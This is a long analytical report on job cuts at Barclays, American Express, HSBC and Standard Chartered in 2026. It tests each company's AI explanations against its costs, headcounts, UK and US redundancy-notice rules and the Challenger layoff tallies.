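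American Express's headcount rose from 76,800 to roughly 78,000 during 2026, or 1.6 per cent, while spending on its cards was up 8 per cent on the year. Spending per employee therefore rose, which could mean that AI had made staff more productive. Higher prices would have the same effect, since an expensive plane ticket takes no more work to process than a cheap one, and Le Caillec acknowledged that higher fares had pushed up airline spending. Revenue per employee is no better as a measure of productivity, because it rises when the company raises its fees. American Express raised the annual fee on its US Platinum Card from $695 to $895 last year, and its income from card fees was more than $400 million higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to Sweet (2026), in *American Express profit jumps as customers stick with the $895 Platinum Card*.

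### Profit, costs and the money for investment

American Express was in good financial health when it cut jobs. In the third quarter, revenue rose 9 per cent to a record $20.1 billion and net income rose 28 per cent to $3.7 billion. A pre-tax gain of $982 million from the sale of a stake in Global Business Travel Group, a business travel company, inflated net income. Excluding that gain and the restructuring charge, earnings per share rose 13 per cent.

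American Express raised only the bottom of its forecast range for this year's adjusted profit, from $17.30 to $17.60 a share. It left the top at $17.90.

Expenses also grew by about 9 per cent to $14.5 billion, roughly $1.2 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. Ingham presents the job cuts as an attempt to offset rising costs, but the company attributed the increase mainly to spending on customers, which removing managers does not reduce. It said this spending rose because customers were using their cards more and because it had added benefits to the Platinum Card.

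The company gave no expected saving in the accounts of its results. Assuming each job costs $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting 3,500 jobs would save $420 million a year, or $105 million a quarter, which is less than a tenth of the $1.2 billion increase. The saving would repay the restructuring charge in about ten months, so the cuts could be well worth making, but they would do little to contain the growth in total costs. Management expected spending on customers to grow much more slowly in the fourth quarter, now that the first year of the new Platinum benefits was over.

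Lower costs are therefore a believable aim, but rising costs are a weak explanation for why the company acted now. The stake sale may explain the timing better, for reasons unrelated to AI. American Express used part of the gain to pay for the restructuring, and Squeri said the charge was larger than the company's usual restructuring charges. A large one-off gain lets executives take a large one-off charge without reporting lower profit.

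The sale also complicates the explanation that the job cuts fund investment. American Express is using money from the stake to pay for the cuts, which free money for investment, but it could have invested more of the gain directly. It returned $2.2 billion to shareholders during the quarter, about five times the yearly saving assumed above. The company could therefore afford new AI systems without cutting 3,500 jobs, though its executives may still prefer to find the money within existing budgets. Management gave no specific plans for capital spending on the call, so the savings are as hard to trace as at Barclays.

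The company may also need more staff to meet new obligations. On 8 October, two weeks before the announcement, US regulators imposed a $350 million penalty for weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. They cited inadequate resources and inexperienced staff, among other failings, and one regulator found that the bank had failed to identify, evaluate and sufficiently report roughly $13 billion of suspicious activity over a decade. American Express neither admitted nor denied the findings. If it hires compliance staff while it removes managers elsewhere, its workforce will shrink by fewer than 3,500. Squeri said he did not expect the penalty or the cost of fixing the weaknesses to change the company's guidance for 2026 or 2027, so there is little reason to think the penalty prompted the cuts.

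### Earlier cuts at the company

American Express made cuts of this size long before it had conversational AI. In 2013 it eliminated 5,400 jobs, about 8.5 per cent of its workforce, mostly in its travel business, where ordinary websites had taken over some of the staff's work as customers began to book trips online. Two years later it announced about 4,000 more job cuts and a $313 million restructuring charge, according to Snyder (2015). That was roughly $78,000 a job, compared with $96,000 this year, and inflation would more than account for the difference.

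The next round, in 2016, looks most like the present one in method. Reuters (2016) reported that the company would overhaul its management, streamline its marketing and cut an unspecified number of jobs to save $1 billion over two years. The company was in a much worse position then than now, as it had lost lucrative contracts with the retailer Costco and the investment firm Fidelity.

These precedents show that American Express can cut several thousand jobs without AI or a record of falling profits. But they are at least ten years old and the company has grown since, so they are a weaker guide to what it would have done this year without AI than Barclays' 2023 cuts are for Barclays.

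### Criticism and the response of investors

American Express shares fell 1.3 per cent in trading before the market opened on 23 October, but the fall is poor evidence of what investors thought of the cuts or of Le Caillec's explanation. Brian Foran, an analyst at the bank Truist, noted that if the drop held, it would be the ninth time in 11 quarters that the shares had fallen after results that beat expectations.

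Most of the criticism in the coverage is about flattening the hierarchy rather than AI. Sellers warns that the remaining managers will have more people to supervise and less time to coach them, and that having fewer junior management posts will leave fewer people with the experience to become senior managers. Star Levandowski of Deputy, a workforce software company, has argued that removing layers brings real gains only when organisations are honest about what middle managers do. Levandowski was writing about employers in general, but the point applies here because a manager's informal work is hard to see on an organisation chart and hard to automate once the post is gone. Squeri did not explain on the call how the company would support managers whose teams grow.

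## HSBC: what unnamed sources reported and what the bank said

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 19 March 2026 that HSBC might cut about 20,000 jobs. This was seven months before Barclays and American Express announced their cuts. The October stories that mention the figure add no new information about it. HSBC declined to comment in March, according to Scottish Financial News' *HSBC considers 20,000 job cuts as Elhedery bets on AI*. Its executives later discussed AI and costs without confirming or denying the figure.

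Bloomberg repeated the same estimate in July, in the Taipei Times article *HSBC announces plan to hire 100 AI specialists* (2026), but this time attributed it to "a person familiar with the deliberations". Several people may have described the bank's review to Bloomberg while only one gave the total.

Reuters treated the matter as unsettled too. *HSBC to open Hong Kong AI institute* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 2 November, named Citi, Standard Chartered and Barclays as lenders that had announced plans that year to cut thousands of jobs. It did not include HSBC, the subject of the article.

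### The March report

Reuters summarised Bloomberg's story the same day, in an article Free Malaysia Today published as *HSBC mulls deep job cuts as AI overhaul unfolds*. Reuters reported that HSBC was weighing cuts that could eventually affect around 20,000 roles, as part of a plan spanning three to five years. The review was at an early stage and the bank had made no final decision. Non-client-facing roles in global service centres were likely to be among the hardest hit. These centres process work for the bank's businesses in other places, so the jobs are mainly middle- and back-office.

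HSBC had 208,720 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2025, so 20,000 roles would be 9.6 per cent of the total. Free Malaysia Today put the number at "over 20,000" in its summary line, while Scottish Financial News reported "up to 20,000". The safest wording is "around 20,000", which Reuters used in the body of its story.

Scottish Financial News adds that the discussions began before the war in the Middle East. The war therefore can't have prompted the review, though it may since have changed what the bank wants to do.

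### Why 20,000 is not the number of people AI would replace

Bloomberg's sources said the reduction could include jobs that go when HSBC sells or leaves a business. Those jobs are unrelated to AI, and many of them may not disappear. When a bank sells an insurance company, the bank's headcount falls, but the insurer's employees usually keep working for the buyer.

HSBC has been selling or leaving a number of businesses. In February it began looking for a buyer for its life insurance manufacturing business in Singapore, and it later sold its Singapore insurance business to the German insurer Allianz for $2.1 billion, according to now財經's *【滙控星設AI中心】港冀銀行加碼投資鞏固國際金融中心地位*. It is also leaving retail banking in Australia, and losses on that exit reduced its third-quarter earnings, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HSBC Q3 2026* (2026). Neither account says how many staff are involved, and it is not publicly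 known whether the 20,000 includes them.

The plan could also include attrition, in which the bank cuts jobs by not replacing people who leave. These cuts may or may not be due to AI. For example, the bank could leave a retired payments clerk's post empty because software has taken over the work or because it has simplified its products.

If 5 per cent of HSBC's staff left each year (an invented rate, and probably a low one), about 10,400 people would go annually, or nearly 42,000 over four years. The bank could then cut 20,000 jobs through attrition alone by leaving fewer than half of the vacancies unfilled. But people don't always leave the posts that the bank wants to close, so it would probably have to dismiss some staff.

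HSBC's workforce was already shrinking before any such plan took effect. 星島頭條's *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10% 集團回應：繼續精簡架構* (2026) calculated from the bank's disclosures that HSBC lost 5,143 staff in the 18 months to the end of June 2026. Of these, 2,559 went in the first half of 2026, which leaves 2,584 for the whole of 2025, so the pace roughly doubled.

If HSBC kept shrinking at its early 2026 pace of about 5,100 jobs a year, it would have 20,000 fewer jobs in just under four years, within the three to five years that Bloomberg reported. This projection relies on only half a year of data, and the figures are net of new hiring. Still, the March total looks less like a sudden break than the headlines suggested. HSBC explained to 星島頭條 that it was continuing to simplify its structure.

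The reported link between AI and the 20,000 jobs rests mostly on what the technology is expected to do. Bloomberg described Elhedery as betting on AI to shrink the middle and back offices. AI may already have replaced some workers in the service centres, but the March story gave no figure for this.

### Guessing the UK's share

About 34,700 of HSBC's staff, or 16.6 per cent, were in the UK at the end of 2025. If the bank cut the 20,000 jobs evenly across countries, Britain would lose about 3,300. There are two reasons to doubt that the cuts would be even, one suggesting that Britain would lose more jobs than this and the other that it would lose fewer.

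Banks tend to put service centres in countries with lower wages, so the UK could lose far fewer than 3,300 jobs if the cuts fall mainly on those centres. But HSBC's recent cuts have been unusually heavy in Britain. 星島頭條 reports that UK staff fell by 10 per cent, apparently over the same 18 months in which the whole group's workforce shrank by 2.4 per cent. If that pattern continues over the next few years, the UK's share of the cuts would be well above 16.6 per cent.

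Elhedery has given only one assurance about jobs in a particular place, Hong Kong. HSBC paid $13.6 billion this year for the 37 per cent of Hang Seng Bank, a Hong Kong lender, that it did not already own, then combined seven of Hang Seng's support departments with its own. On 4 August Elhedery said the group had promised not to lay anyone off because of the buyout, according to 星島頭條's *滙豐重申私有化恒生不裁員 整合助上客量按季多1倍 艾橋智：內地收緊跨境投資無礙開戶量* (2026). HSBC could still cut the same jobs for other reasons, including AI.

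### The UK wealth business

The *Financial Times* reported on 7 October that a much smaller part of the bank was due to lose a much larger share of its staff, and much sooner.

| | Bloomberg, March | *Financial Times*, October |
|---|---|---|
| Part of HSBC | Whole group, mainly global service centres | UK wealth management |
| Roles | Mostly jobs without client contact | Financial advisers, managers and specialists |
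| Size | About 20,000 roles, or about 10% | About half of managers and specialists, up to about 70% of advisers |
| Timing | Three to five years | Departures by the end of October |
| Stage | Early review, no decision | Consultation under way |
| HSBC's response | Declined to comment | A statement about digital products, with no numbers |

The wealth cuts do not appear to be the first part of the March plan, because financial advisers spend much of the day with clients and Bloomberg's sources had pointed to staff who do not. But the sources said that service-centre roles would be among the worst affected, which does not rule out cuts elsewhere, so the 20,000 may or may not include the wealth jobs.

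Nobody has published the number of people affected. HSBC does not disclose how many staff its UK wealth business employs, and the *Financial Times* reported only that the business was thought to have hundreds of relationship managers, who look after clients' dealings with the bank as a whole. The 70 per cent applies to financial advisers, who recommend investments or pensions. The roles may overlap, but multiplying 70 per cent by the number of relationship managers would not show how many advisers are affected.

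If the business had, hypothetically, 400 advisers and 400 managers and specialists, the reported cuts would remove 280 advisers and 200 managers and specialists. Those 480 jobs would be 1.4 per cent of HSBC's UK staff and equal to 2.4 per cent of the 20,000 in the March report. Even if the true number were twice as high, the cuts would be small for the group, though severe for this business.

香港商報's *滙豐英國財管業務據報裁員、波及所有部門 財務顧問裁減7成人手 以AI服務高端客* gives a fuller account of the *Financial Times* story in Chinese. It reports that the cuts reach every department of the wealth business and quotes a source who called them deep and wide-ranging and said almost the whole team was going. That is hard to reconcile with a plan that keeps half of the managers and specialists. The source may have meant one team, or may have been upset.

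### What AI is supposed to do for wealth clients

None of the accounts describes an AI system that would replace the advisers. 香港商報 writes that HSBC wants to use AI to serve wealthy clients better, while Norman links the cuts to a push to lower costs. Either aim could involve software that prepares advisers' paperwork or software that answers clients directly, and the two would affect jobs very differently.

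HSBC does not mention AI in the parts of its statement to the *Financial Times* that The Business Times and 香港商報 carry. It refers to digitally enabled "journeys", which is banking jargon for the steps a customer takes to do something, such as opening an investment account. A good website could provide those without AI.

If HSBC kept the same clients and removed 70 per cent of the advisers, each remaining adviser would have 3.3 times as many clients (1 ÷ 0.3). An assistant that writes up meetings and drafts recommendations would have to save an extraordinary amount of time to make that possible, so a productivity gain is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. HSBC probably means to stop offering some clients a personal adviser and give them an app or a relationship manager instead. AI would be replacing advisers if the app used it to give advice, but if the app only let clients choose funds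 from a list, the bank would be withdrawing a service without replacing anyone with AI.

There is also a commercial history behind the cuts. Two years ago HSBC was hiring heavily in UK wealth management and private banking, with the aim of doubling the assets it managed to £100 billion by the end of 2030. 香港商報 calls the new plan a reversal of that strategy. Assets stood at just over £62 billion at the end of 2025. (Norman's figure of £134 billion for UK wealth balances, split about equally between private banking and the Premier accounts for affluent customers, must be a wider measure.)

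HSBC's target of doubling assets to £100 billion implies that it started with about £50 billion. Assets had therefore grown by roughly a quarter, so the hiring drive had not obviously failed. To reach the target, assets would need to grow by a further 10 per cent a year for five years, with far fewer advisers to bring in the money. Managers may think that software and richer clients will make up for the lost advisers. It is also possible that the new advisers cost more than they earned, which would have given HSBC a reason to let them go regardless of AI. The bank has published nothing that would show whether either explanation is right.

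On 27 October, when most of the affected staff should have been about to leave, a Now財經 headline reported that finance chief Pam Kaur had called UK wealth one of the group's priorities and said it was still adding staff. The two reports can both be true. HSBC could dismiss advisers who serve moderately wealthy customers while recruiting private bankers for the very rich. It could also hire fewer people than it cuts, for example by removing 400 and hiring 50. As the headline reports her remark, Kaur did not deny the cuts or say whether the wealth business would end up smaller. But if HSBC is still adding staff there, it is harder to believe that the bank thinks AI can run UK wealth management without people.

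According to an earlier headline in The Straits Times, HSBC was also seeking 100 wealth relationship managers in Singapore, alongside 100 AI specialists. If AI had made the relationship manager's job obsolete, it would be odd for HSBC to recruit for it in another rich city with many of the same tools. Demand for wealth management is probably growing faster in Asia than in Britain, which may explain more about who is hired and fired than AI does.

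### What Elhedery said about jobs

At an investor event in May, Elhedery said everyone knew that "generative AI will destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs". He did not want staff to be anxious about the change or resist it. He said "I need 200,000 colleagues with us on this journey", and that the number of colleagues left at the end was not the problem.

That last remark comes closest to the March report. The 200,000 is roughly HSBC's whole workforce, and Elhedery acknowledged that fewer might remain. But he gave no number or date, and the remark would fit a loss of 2,000 jobs as well as one of 20,000. He was also trying to persuade employees to use the tools, and forecasting mass redundancies would have made that harder.

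He has also made softer comments, stressing that humans would remain central to banks for their judgement, decision-making and accountability, according to Taipei Times. That is a stronger argument for keeping financial advisers, who are paid for their judgement, than for keeping service-centre clerks, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan to remove up to 70 per cent of the advisers. In Hong Kong on 2 November he said that AI was "going to transform jobs" and that HSBC was rolling out AI training to its entire workforce.

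### What Kaur said about savings

Kaur's explanation of the savings so far has little in common with the reports about AI. On 27 October she reported savings of $1.9 billion, which left little to save in the fourth quarter to reach the target of $2 billion by the end of 2026, raised from $1.5 billion. She attributed the savings to the reorganisation that began at the start of 2025, changes in senior posts, and simpler products and processes. She did not mention AI in the remarks that Now財經 quotes.

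AI may have contributed to the last of those items. Elhedery has talked of giving all staff generative AI tools to simplify processes and policies, so AI may have helped with any process that became simpler in 2026. Even then, it would account for only part of one item in Kaur's list, because the reorganisation and the changes at the top were decisions about who reports to whom.

The earlier job losses fit her account. Elhedery launched his restructuring in October 2024, and since then the number of managing directors has fallen by 15 per cent, according to Scottish Financial News. He also closed smaller investment banking operations in the US and Europe. In its latest annual report HSBC disclosed $1 billion of restructuring costs, mostly severance pay.

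Dividing the $1.9 billion by the net loss of 5,143 staff gives about $370,000 per person, far more than an ordinary bank employee costs. Part of the reason must be that the programme removed highly paid senior staff. The net figure also understates how many people left, because HSBC was hiring at the same time, and some savings may have come from things other than pay. Regardless of how these factors combine, the programme did not use AI to do the work of thousands of junior clerks.

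HSBC expects operating expenses to grow by about 1 per cent in 2026 on the measure it uses for its targets, according to now財經's *滙控丨第三季稅前盈利升32% 回購規模維持10億美元*, and perhaps slightly more if strong results lead it to pay larger bonuses, so the $2 billion is evidently a gross saving. That programme is nearly finished. Investors will want to know what comes next, and a plan to shrink the back office over three to five years would be an obvious answer. This is a reason to take Bloomberg's story seriously, but it isn't evidence for the number.

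HSBC's third-quarter results showed no urgent need to cut jobs. Pre-tax profit rose 32 per cent to $9.6 billion, partly because the bank had set aside $1.4 billion for legal costs a year earlier. Wealth revenue was flat at $2.7 billion, after growth of 15 and 23 per cent in the first two quarters, as KSL reports. The slowdown is weak evidence of a motive for the UK cuts, because the $2.7 billion covers wealth across the group and HSBC was already consulting staff in Britain when it published the figure.

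### The Google deal and the AI centres

HSBC had 100 generative AI systems in use, according to its 2025 annual report, and about 85 per cent of staff had access to an in-house assistant that translates and summarises documents. In June 2026 the bank signed a contract with Google Cloud, which Computer Weekly's *HSBC pens artificial intelligence deal with Google Cloud* (2026) describes as running for several years.

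HSBC's deal with Google Cloud should let AI complete 200 more tasks, according to *HSBC targets $100m in savings with Google Cloud AI tie-up* (Norman, 2026). The first uses are in "hyper-personalised" wealth management, financial crime control and client service tools. HSBC expects the most valuable projects to make or save at least $100 million.

This is the best support in the bank's own announcements for the idea that AI is changing its wealth business, but the dates support it less well. HSBC announced the deal on 17 June and planned for the UK staff to leave by the end of October, four and a half months later. A large bank would struggle to build, test and roll out a system for giving financial advice in that time. If HSBC has the Google tools in mind, it is cutting these jobs more because it expects AI to do the work than because AI already does it, unless an older system is already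 doing the work.

The $100 million is also small compared with the 20,000 job cuts in the March report. If a service-centre job costs $50,000 a year and the whole $100 million is an annual saving on pay, it would cover 2,000 jobs, a tenth of that number. Some of the money may instead be new revenue, which requires no job cuts. HSBC did say "at least", and Google is not its only supplier, so the sum does not disprove the larger figure. But no AI project that the bank has put a value on is nearly large enough to account for 20,000 job cuts.

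HSBC's plans for AI hiring are smaller still. *Latest news* (2026), from HSBC, announced on 27 July that the bank had chosen Singapore for a "Global AI Centre of Excellence", to open in the second half of the year. HSBC wants more than 100 specialists there, who will begin with digital payments and AI agents for corporate treasury, the department that manages a company's cash. They will also work with wealth management teams, but UK financial advice is not among the centre's first projects.

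According to now財經's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, the centre was meant partly to reassure Singapore that HSBC would stay committed after selling the insurance business to Allianz. Hong Kong's banking regulator then asked the bank why it had not put the centre in China. HSBC declined to comment.

Hong Kong is getting its own institute, which Elhedery said on 2 November should open in the first quarter of 2027 with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as its main academic partner. He did not say how many people it would employ. On 3 December HSBC named Laura Cao as chief AI officer for Asia and the Middle East (李, 2026, *滙豐任命Laura Cao為亞洲及中東首席人工智能總監*). Cao starts on 20 January 2027 and will lead a team of technology and AI specialists from Hong Kong.

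These posts support what Elhedery said about creating jobs, but a hundred specialists in Singapore would replace only one in every 200 of the jobs in the March report. The bank wants people with skills in data science, language processing and AI governance. A financial adviser who has to leave HSBC in Britain is unlikely to get one of these posts, and would have to move to Singapore to take it.

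## Official notices and layoff tallies as records of the reason

Barclays, American Express and HSBC chose how much to tell investors and journalists about AI. Employers have less freedom in the notices the law requires before large layoffs. In Britain, those notices must give the reasons for the redundancies. US federal law usually does not require employers to give a reason, but New York State has asked them about automation since March 2025.

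### What British employers must disclose

The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires an employer to consult collectively when it proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. It must cover ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and mitigate their effects. The employer must try to reach agreement, though the Act does not require one.

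An establishment is usually the local unit where people work, not the whole company. A bank that made 15 people redundant at each of ten branches could therefore dismiss 150 without triggering the duty. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds a second trigger that counts redundancies across the whole business, but the government does not plan to bring it into force until 2027.

These minimum periods help to date HSBC's decision. If the bank planned to dismiss 100 or more wealth staff at one establishment, with the first leaving on 31 October, it had to begin consulting by 16 September, three weeks before the *Financial Times* story. Barclays had until 16 November to begin consulting on any group of that size due to start leaving on 31 December.

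At the start of consultation the employer must give staff representatives certain information in writing:

- the reasons for its proposals
- the number and kinds of employees it may dismiss, and how many of each kind work at the establishment
- how it will select people, and how and when it will carry out the dismissals
- how it will calculate any redundancy pay above the legal minimum
- how many agency workers it uses, where, and for what work.

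The Act does not mention AI, but the law requires employers to give their actual reasons, so an employer cutting jobs because of AI should say so. Giving a false reason can be expensive. When UK Coal closed its Ellington colliery, it told the miners' union that flooding had made the pit unsafe. A tribunal found that the real reason was economic and awarded the miners 90 days' pay, then the maximum. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the award in 2007. Since April 2026 the maximum has been 180 days' pay.

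An employer can give a true reason in general terms. "Changes in technology and working methods" would cover a coding assistant, a new records system and a merger of two teams. The employer must also notify the government on form HR1, where the standard reasons have included new technology and changes in working methods, with no separate option for AI. The government does not publish individual employers' forms, so outsiders can't use them to check what Barclays told investors. Unite, however, represents Barclays staff and is entitled to the written reasons for any redundancies in Britain that trigger consultation. These rules don't cover the posts in India.

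### US notices and New York's question

The US equivalent is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It requires employers with at least 100 staff to give the affected workers or their union, the state and the local government 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or site closure. The notice gives dates, job titles and numbers. Employers have to give a reason only for providing less than 60 days' notice, not for the job cuts themselves.

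Many large job cuts don't require a notice. Apart from closures, the Act applies only when an employer lays off at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. A company that cut 5 per cent of its jobs evenly would reach 500 only at a site with at least 10,000 employees. American Express could therefore cut many US jobs without a federal notice if it spread the cuts across its offices and closed none.

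New York's own law is stricter and requires 90 days' notice. Its threshold for a large site is 250 people, which a 5 per cent cut would reach at an office of 5,000. News reports of the American Express announcement did not mention a notice in New York or anywhere else. If the company filed a New York notice on the day of the announcement, 23 October, the layoffs it covered could not begin before 21 January 2027.

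New York's notice form has a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the layoffs. Employers who tick it must specify the technology, such as AI or robots. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the box was added, and that none had ticked it.

### How the Challenger count works

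The best-known count of announced US job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help departing staff find new work. Its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) contains enough detail to reconstruct most of the counting method.

The firm starts with announcements by US-based employers. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, says the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. The firm must also use other sources, because its July report discusses a 12-person cut at a New York hospital system and links to a union press release and a news article.

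The firm then records the number of jobs in the announcement, even if the employer plans to make the cuts over several years. CME Group notes that a counted cut may be the removal of an unfilled or planned post rather than a dismissal, and that some cuts may never take place.

The next item is the location, which is either the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. The regional tables for January to July add up to 477,033, the national total, so the firm assigned every cut to a US state or the District of Columbia. It has no category for cuts abroad.

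Finally, the firm assigns a reason, relying heavily on how clearly the employer has stated one. Two cases from July show this. The payments company Visa announced a 7 per cent reduction and attributed it to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. The firm classed all those cuts as AI. The hospital system Montefiore cut 12 posts for nurses who checked whether treatment was necessary (utilization reviews) after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing them, which hospital leaders called misleading. The firm put the 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because Montefiore had not made clear which product it was using.

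Montefiore looks closer to a case of replacement than Visa does, since software arrived and the people who had done a specific task left. Visa's explanation, at least as the firm summarised it, was about how AI would affect work in future. Of the two, only Visa's cuts count towards the AI total, so the total includes cuts made in anticipation of AI's effects and can miss a likely case of replacement.

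The 25 categories in the firm's table of reasons add up to exactly 477,033, so no job is counted twice. When an employer gives several reasons, the firm seems to choose one, or perhaps to divide the cuts between them, but the July report gives no rule for choosing. If an executive blames weak sales, too many managers and AI for 1,000 cuts, the AI total could rise by 1,000 or not at all, depending on which reason the firm treats as the main one.

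### Whether the October bank cuts are in the count

Employers cited AI for only 1,265 job cuts in October, according to the firm's figures in International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). American Express estimated its cut at about 3,500 jobs, so the firm cannot have attributed the whole cut to AI that month.

It could have counted only the US share. If American Express spread the cuts evenly, that would be about 1,200 jobs, which would fit within the month's AI total but make up nearly all of it. The firm also usually records the announced figure. "Restructuring" is a more likely category, because Squeri's stated aim, as quoted by Rogers, was a "more agile and efficient organization", and the company took a restructuring charge. Le Caillec's remarks about automating later were less direct than Visa's explanation.

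The count covers US-based employers, and Barclays and HSBC are based in Britain, so it should not include the 5,000 cuts at Barclays or the UK wealth cuts at HSBC. A layoff at either bank's New York office might still enter the count through a state notice. The count can therefore provide context for the Barclays and HSBC stories but cannot confirm them.

### The figures for 2026

US-based employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71 per cent from 43,994 in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The total for the year reached 692,510, down 41 per cent from the first 11 months of 2025.

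AI's share varied widely during the year. The table combines Blumenfeld's figures with the July report, the AI counts in International Business Times and the total of 617,189 through October in EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). The August and September figures come from subtraction, which is accurate only if the firm did not revise earlier months.

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI share |
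|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 23.6% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 7.7% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |

US employers attributed relatively few job cuts to AI in October 2026, although the AI-attributed cuts at Barclays and American Express received press coverage. In October 2025, employers cited AI for 31,039 cuts.

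A few large announcements can explain swings of this size. May contributed 38,579 AI cuts, more than a quarter of the total for the 11 months. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, which CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) links to automation. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, so this plan probably accounts for most of the state's figure. If the firm that compiles the tally classed the plan as AI, it also accounts for most of the month's AI total, even though some of the jobs may last until 2030.

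November's AI cuts also came from a wider range of industries. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. Market and economic conditions were still the most common reason, accounting for a third of all cuts.

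### A larger share of a smaller total

Through September, employers had announced 573,195 cuts, 39 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while AI's share had risen to 21 per cent. The two trends are compatible because cuts for other reasons fell by far more than AI cuts rose. The figures through November give an exact comparison:

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts citing AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +87,699 |
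| Cuts for other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −566,010 |
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −478,311 |
| AI share | 4.7% | 20.6% | |

If employers had cited AI for as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, its share would still have nearly doubled to 9 per cent (54,694 ÷ 604,811), because other cuts halved. The rest of the rise comes from the additional 87,699 cuts attributed to AI. A headline that gives only the share therefore exaggerates the growth in these cuts, though their number did grow by 160 per cent.

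Federal workforce reductions inflated the 2025 figures, and government cuts have since fallen by 92 per cent to 23,794. That implies about 297,000 government cuts in the same months of 2025, so the drop accounts for more than half of the overall decline. Excluding government, announced cuts fell by roughly 23 per cent rather than 41. The smaller total is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is eliminating jobs in private companies.

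Employers have also become more willing to name AI. The firm put 20,219 cuts in the "possibly AI" category in 2025, but only the 12 Montefiore nurses in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the growth in AI cuts may therefore come from employers stating the reason more plainly, but this can't explain all of it. Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts brings the total for the whole year to 75,055, still well below the 112,713 in the first seven months of 2026.

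*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the count records employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what drove each cut. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told the publication that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse". Her claim is about the whole economy, so AI could still have replaced particular teams at some firms.

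The tally also covers only a small part of US job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers, has in recent years usually estimated between 1.5 and 2 million layoffs and discharges a month, while announced cuts average about 63,000 a month. Small firms rarely announce it when they let a few people go. Neither count includes jobs that a company never advertised because software could do the work.

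### Why the reason may depend on who is asking

In the July report, Andy Challenger said that citing AI for layoffs can please investors but may put off a company's staff and potential applicants. He thought this was why companies had moved from hedging to citing AI aggressively. An executive on an earnings call can also speak loosely, since "AI is changing how we work" is true of most large banks and doesn't commit the speaker to any claim about a particular job.

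Companies have reason to overstate AI's role in job cuts to investors and to understate it on a legal form. Ticking the box on New York's form will not impress investors, and it gives unions, reporters and politicians a written admission tied to named job titles at a particular site. A company can easily defend leaving the box blank if the cut has several causes.

Honest employers could also give different answers to investors and to New York. A company that cuts managers because it expects to automate their work in 2028 can truthfully tell investors that AI is part of its plan, and can reasonably leave the state's box blank because no technology has yet taken over the work. The same is true of a company that cuts marketing staff to pay for computing power. New York's question best suits cases where technology has replaced workers, while a company talking to investors may mean any link between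 AI and a job cut.

Still, it is surprising that none of about 160 companies answered yes. AI accounted for 4.5 per cent of announced US job cuts in 2025, and the same share of 160 companies would be about seven. This comparison is rough because large technology companies made many of the AI cuts, so the share of employers citing AI was probably smaller than the share of jobs. But the lack of any yes answers suggests that at least some companies were more cautious about citing AI on the form than in public.

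A bill in Congress would require employers to disclose more. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would have to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, had hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for the same reason. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

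The question about vacancies would be the most useful addition, because it could show changes such as American Express's slower hiring of customer service staff, which neither WARN notices nor the Challenger count records. The layoff figures would still depend on each employer's judgement of what counts as "because of AI". Andy Challenger expects companies to become "even more careful in their announcements" as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. A disclosure law could therefore reduce the number of cuts that employers attribute to AI without saving any jobs.

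## Cuts at other banks and surveys of the industry

Standard Chartered announced a bigger cut than Barclays five months earlier, and its chief executive linked it to technology far more directly. The London-based bank said on 19 May 2026 that by 2030 it would remove 15 per cent of the more than 52,000 roles in its corporate functions, or support departments. Reuters put the loss at more than 7,000 jobs (Aaj TV, *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs*, 2026). Sledge (2026) gives 7,800 in *Major British bank to slash 7,800 jobs*, which is exactly 15 per cent of 52,000 and 9.5 per cent of the bank's total staff of nearly 82,000.

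Bill Winters, the chief executive of Standard Chartered, told reporters, "It's not cost-cutting." He said the bank was "replacing in some cases lower-value human capital" with the money it was investing. Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called the phrase disturbing, and shareholders and employees also complained. The next day Winters said that people had taken the remark out of context and that roles disappear because of "changes in the work, not the value of our people", according to Morningstar's *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"*. He later apologised for upsetting colleagues.

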